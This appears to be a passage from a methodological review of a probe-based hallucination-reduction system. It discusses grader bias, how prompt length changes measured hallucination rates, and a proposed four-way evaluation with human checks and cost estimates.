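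Random grading mistakes affect the untrained and trained models alike, so they tend to shrink the measured difference between them rather than create a false improvement. Systematic mistakes are more dangerous because they can create one. For example, if Gemini often rejects true claims about obscure court cases because its searches find nothing, the probes will learn to flag these claims and the system will withdraw them. Gemini will then grade each withdrawal as a success, even though the answer has lost a true fact.

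In reply, Prasad and colleagues point to their manual checks of more than 500 random examples. For each, they repeated the web search independently and examined the boundaries of the claim, the label and the reasons for it. A sample this large could give a fairly precise estimate of Gemini's accuracy. If Gemini had been right in 90% of 500 cases, the margin of error would be under three percentage points. But they did not publish a rate of agreement, so readers cannot tell how much the checks support the result. They also made these checks throughout the project, so some may concern earlier versions of the labelling procedure.

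*Max-pooling Network Revisited* (Fujikawa and Sato, 2026) gives an example of more informative reporting. Fujikawa and Sato trained hallucination detectors on labels from GPT-5 mini, then compared the model's labels with human labels for 1,853 answers to TruthfulQA questions. The labels agreed for 95.3% of the answers. GPT-5 mini rejected 8.5% of the answers that people considered correct, but accepted only 0.5% of those they considered incorrect. A grader with this pattern would make a cautious system look better than it is, because it would sometimes count withdrawing a true claim as an improvement.

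The agreement is probably somewhat inflated, because Fujikawa and Sato started with 2,000 answers and dropped those that the grader first rejected and then accepted on a second look. A grader needs a separate check for each kind of text it judges, and they point out that this one doesn't validate their labels for LongFact, where the grader had neither reference answers nor web search.

### How the prompt changes the hallucination rate

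The measured hallucination rate also depends heavily on what the prompt asks for. Fujikawa and Sato needed longer answers for one of their experiments, so they added an instruction to the LongFact prompts to write a certain number of words and numbered points. The table shows the share of answers that GPT-5 mini judged to be hallucinated.

| Model | Original prompt | About 180 words, three points | About 750 words, ten points |
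|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 83.6% | 12.3% | 7.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 72.8% | 14.8% | 3.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, without instruction tuning | 92.9% | 90.4% | 91.2% |

The fall is surprising because each label covers a whole answer, and a longer answer has more room for errors. The instruction may have led the two instruction-tuned models to explain general points instead of naming specific people and dates. The grader, which relied on its own knowledge, may also have been more likely to accept well-organized text. The experiment changed length and structure together, so it cannot separate their effects. Fujikawa and Sato call their interpretation provisional and warn against comparing results across prompts.

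RLFR's test prompts encourage as many specific details as possible. The comparison between the untrained model and RLFR is fair, since both received the same prompts. But the reduction in false claims may not be the same size when someone asks for a short explanation, where there are fewer false claims to remove and false alarms may matter more.

### A test for skills, content and readability

A more complete test would compare four versions of Gemma on the same prompts:

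1. The untrained model alone.
2. The untrained model with an instruction to leave out anything it isn't sure of.
3. The trained model alone.
4. The full system, with revisions inserted.

For other skills, the researchers would first adjust the harness until the untrained model came close to its published scores. They would then run all four versions on benchmarks that require written answers, including math and programming, and record how often the probes interrupted a correct solution. They should decide in advance how large a loss they would accept, such as two points. If two versions differ in whether they get a question right on a share d of n questions, the margin of error for the change in score is at most about

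1.96 × √(d / n).

With d = 10%, a margin of one point requires about 3,800 questions. On the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond, the margin would be 4.4 points.

To measure how informative the answers are, the researchers could use 300 factual prompts. A third would be ordinary questions, a third would request as much detail as possible, and a third would set a length. Before looking at any answers, the researchers would compile a list of perhaps 30 weighted facts for each prompt from good sources. An answer would get credit for a fact only if it stated the fact without later withdrawing it. Reporting weighted recall next to factual precision would show whether a version had become more accurate by leaving out important facts.

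To test readability, human readers would compare pairs of complete answers without being told which system wrote them, and rate clarity and usefulness separately from accuracy. The inserted revisions are easy to recognize and could reveal the system, so it would help to add a version in which the model rewrites the finished answer without the false claims and the interruptions. Readers would also mark every incoherent answer. If they found none among the 300 answers from the full system, the true rate would probably be below 1%.

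The grader that counts false claims should come from a different company than the one that labelled the training data. People would check 250 of its verdicts on the untrained model and 250 on the full system, and the study would report how many true claims it rejected and how many false claims it accepted for each. If the grader rejected true claims equally often for both but accepted more false claims from the full system, part of the measured improvement would be a grading error.

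Most of the cost would be people's time. Four versions of 300 answers, with about 60 claims per answer, contain about 72,000 claims. Checking each claim twice, with ten claims per search request, would take about 14,400 requests and cost about $500 at the price Prasad and colleagues paid.
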